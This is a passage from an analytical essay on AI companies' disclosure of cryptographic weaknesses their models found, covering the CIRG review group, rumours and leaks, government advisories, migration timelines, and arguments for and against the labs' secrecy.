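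A much longer delay would probably have failed, because several groups were working on related problems. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, and it mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Holding the papers back for a year would mainly have withheld them from the researchers who have to decide whether the standards are safe.

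### The review group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) became public only in the last days of the delay. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) counted 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, all serving in a personal capacity. Basis Desk traces the group to an initiative by Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, of the Swiss university EPFL, to coordinate AI companies, NIST and academics. About 20 lattice specialists had met at MIT before Anthropic sent out roughly 26 results.

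The group could judge the mathematics better than a general safety evaluator could, but it could review only what a company gave it. Its website did not explain how it chose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Steve Weis, who announced the group on social media, works at Anthropic. He said that CIRG was independent and not an Anthropic group. The published assessment supports him, because it describes the attack's limits and includes a request to AI companies for more information. Drake says the organizers hope to turn the group into an independent nonprofit.

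CIRG wants the companies to share which systems they tried to attack, which ones resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would be useful even when they have to withhold an attack. An engineer choosing between two schemes would like to know that one survived a thousand hours of work by a strong model, and publishing that fact would help attackers little.

### How word got out

Anthropic planned to publish the lattice papers on Wednesday 25 November, according to Drake. It moved the date to Friday because of the Thanksgiving holiday, then to Monday 30 November. The rumours peaked during the extra weekend.

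On Saturday 28 November, *The Guardian* described rumours that AI companies had made major discoveries about cryptography, but noted that no company had confirmed any. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase responded the same day. It said it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat, and that no public information confirmed the rumour of a fast method for factoring large numbers. Such a method would let an attacker work out RSA users' private keys.

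By Sunday the factoring rumour had spread widely. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a social media user who predicted "apocalyptic" results if it was true. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written in a comment on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" about the companies. According to TWiT's *Did AI Break Cryptography?* (2026), some people claimed that Anthropic could break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, and well-known figures repeated the claim. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports another rumour, that AI models were close to solving P versus NP.

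Weis's announcement of the review group added to the speculation. The group's website listed a statement as "Forthcoming" without naming its subject, and Weis had to explain that he had not meant his post as a hint. Schneier (2026) warned on Monday in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result can astonish cryptographers without letting anyone read real messages. Anthropic published its papers that day, and nothing in them supported the RSA claim.

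Drake attributes the rumours to accidental leaks. He thinks that too many people were told and that they should have used an encrypted messaging service such as Signal instead of Slack. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also mentions vague posts by AI company employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. Better software would not have stopped these posts. Some rumours may not have come from the lattice review, because by then both companies reportedly had a second secret about encryption.

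The leak revealed little more than the existence of a finding, and people guessed the rest. This helped attackers little, since the guesses were wrong and the real attack was useless. But it alarmed everyone else, and companies had to answer questions about a break in RSA that was not in the papers. Anthropic could have avoided some of this by publishing on the original date. It could also have confirmed on Saturday that lattice results were coming and that they did not affect RSA, which would have revealed almost nothing attackers could use.

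On Monday, commentators reassured the public that the encryption in daily use was safe. They were right about the lattice papers, but two days later the US government announced that other AI discoveries affected some of the encryption in use. Outside experts had answered honestly from what they could see, but the public could easily have assumed that their assessment of one set of papers covered everything the companies knew.

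### What officials have confirmed about the third finding

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a notice quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency attributed the urgency partly to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

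That same day, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said jointly that AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two announcements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both can be true, though the agencies did not explain how. An attack may be too expensive today and still be a good reason to start replacing a system that takes years to replace.

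Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. On 3 December NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards.

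Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they had discovered the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses lie in the mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. No patch can correct a flaw in a scheme's mathematics, so people have to replace the scheme everywhere they use it.

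None of these official statements names the affected algorithm or gives the cost of an attack, and none gives a date of discovery.

### What comes from unnamed sources and inference

The claim that the weaknesses concern elliptic curves comes from less formal sources. *The New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarizes the report and classes it as a rumour because the sources are unnamed. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, passes on Schneier's caution that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a scheme broken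 when an attack takes less computation than the scheme's designers promised, even if it still takes too much for anyone to carry out.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, reached a similar conclusion without an inside source. He studied which algorithms the NSA wanted people to stop using and which it would tolerate for a while, and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Engineers had similarly exposed the Meltdown flaw by visibly preparing a defence.

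His inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that none of the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove is approved for national security systems, and that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken or weakened them. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, did receive a briefing. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, which is sensible for planning but doesn't establish that both are. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the announcements.

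The hints make elliptic curves the most likely subject, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent hints would be, because Schneier's source and the newspaper's sources could be the same people.

If the reported dates are right, a second company had most of the result within two months. The companies say that their researchers found the weaknesses "separately", but OpenAI may still have heard that there was something to find. If it hadn't, another capable laboratory could make the same discovery at any time. If it had, knowing that the weaknesses existed was enough to prompt a successful search, and the warning of 2 December has since made their existence public.

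### What the window achieved

According to the reported dates, one to two months passed between Anthropic's discovery and the government's warning. Some defenders used that time. Prince was briefed, and Apple, Amazon, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in backing the government's guidance on the day it appeared. But the government and the companies failed to prepare one clear message. By Saturday a US official was assuring the public that "the world is not ending". Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves for its signatures, fell sharply that week, Caputo and colleagues report.

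Since the warning, only the details have been secret. This second stage is more useful, because everyone can start moving to the new standards. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, lists several new dates:

| Who | Planned change |
|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates that identify websites | Post-quantum certificates from early February 2027 |
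| Google's Chrome browser | Will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems moved by mid-2027, critical ones sooner |
| Cloudflare | Full post-quantum protection in 2027 instead of 2029 |

The US government as a whole will take much longer. An executive order of June 2026 set deadlines for its most important systems, 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures, and gave agencies until 2035 to finish. The December announcements may bring these dates forward.

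Secrecy helps these groups unevenly, as the formula from the first section shows. Suppose the method was still secret on 2 December and the secret fails from then on at a rate of either 0.4 a year, the invented figure used earlier, or 2 a year, at which it would last six months on average.

| Time needed to replace the encryption | Chance the method is still secret, at 0.4 a year | Chance the method is still secret, at 2 a year |
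|---|---|---|
| 7 months, as at the AI companies | 79% | 31% |
| 4 years, if a system finishes at the end of 2030 | 20% | Under 0.1% |
| 9 years, if a system finishes at the end of 2035 | 3% | Almost none |

A few months of secrecy can therefore protect an organization that controls its own systems and starts migrating immediately, but it does almost nothing for one that won't finish until 2035, whatever the companies do. Such an organization has to hope the attack remains expensive or find a stopgap, such as the larger versions of established algorithms that the NSA suggests for systems that can't yet migrate.

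Delaying a warning leaves defenders less time to act before the secret fails. At a failure rate of 2 a year, an organization that needs seven months to respond has a 31% chance of finishing in time if it is warned on the day of discovery, but only 22% if it is warned two months later. A warning also shows rivals and attackers where to look, whenever it comes. If it doubled the failure rate from then on, the organization's chance would be about 10% with an immediate warning and 7% with a two-month delay. Waiting helps only if the time is used for something else, such as preparing key defenders in private.

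Some of the harm also comes before anyone has a working attack. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Anyone who recorded a message in November can read it once they break the key exchange that protected it, even if the website changed its encryption in December. Signatures are different because a forger has to succeed while people still accept the old scheme.

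Many websites can protect new messages quickly. Chrome and Mozilla recommend that server operators enable a hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. If their software already supports it, this is a much smaller job than replacing every certificate and device, so even a month's delay in the warning can matter to people whose messages someone is recording. The hybrid also avoids relying only on structured lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and the other standards to which everyone is now moving. Anthropic said that its lattice papers "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

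A defender may need little detail about a weakness to act. Hours after the government's warning, the owner or owners of four bitcoin wallets untouched since the currency's first year moved 50 bitcoins from each to newer, more secure types of address. People who have lost access to their old wallets can't do the same, however long the details stay secret.

### The case for the laboratories

The companies told the government about the weaknesses instead of exploiting them or keeping quiet, and the public got a warning while the method was still secret. They are moving their own systems years earlier than planned, following the advice they support. They have also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

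They argue that this research has to continue because others will do it anyway. In their statement, they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing it, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company that never tested its models on cryptography might release one that could break a common encryption scheme, and learn of the danger from an attacker.

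The finding is also close to an ideal case for delaying publication, because ordinary defenders can act on the warning without knowing the method, and publishing the method would mostly help attackers who couldn't have discovered it themselves.

### The case against them

The companies and the government made it harder for defenders to set priorities by withholding the name of the algorithm. An operator with a thousand systems would like to know whether to replace elliptic curves before RSA, or whether RSA is a safe stopgap. Specialists and well-equipped attackers can follow Valsorda's reasoning and make a good guess, but administrators of small organizations are the least likely to have read it. Official confirmation would still help an attacker who was unsure where to spend money, but the secrecy protects less with each public hint.

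Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, fears that uncertainty will lead to a rushed upgrade. A hurried upgrade costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems while it is under way. He also understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. The lattice papers had a named group of reviewers and a published assessment, but the third finding, which affects far more people, has neither. The public has to rely on the judgement of two competing companies and the governments they have briefed.

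The NSA's part in the decision raises the issue of the government's own conflict of interest. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. He has no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to classified information could answer. He argues that such decisions should involve people from outside the intelligence agencies, and doubts that the government's process for deciding when to reveal flaws covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

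The companies' strongest argument for doing the research is that adversaries will make similar discoveries whatever American laboratories do. If so, the case for keeping the research private is weaker, because the method will not stay secret for long and independent cryptographers need to see it before then to check which other systems share the weakness. The new safeguards could also hinder these cryptographers. CIRG used AI models to refine Anthropic's lattice attack and estimate its cost, work that a crude filter might flag as an attempt to build a weapon.

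The companies also refuse to give exact dates of discovery. They may fear that a timeline would show how difficult the work was, but without one, outsiders cannot tell how long defenders waited for a warning. Publishing a hash of the findings would at least have proved that they existed by a certain date, but the joint statement does not mention one.

The companies could answer several of these objections without revealing the method. A small panel of cryptographers from several countries could read the findings in confidence and report publicly on how urgent they are, as CIRG did for the lattice papers. The companies could also set a date for reconsidering publication. Mid-2027 would make sense, because by then Chrome should have stopped trusting the P-256 keys and both companies expect to have replaced their own encryption.
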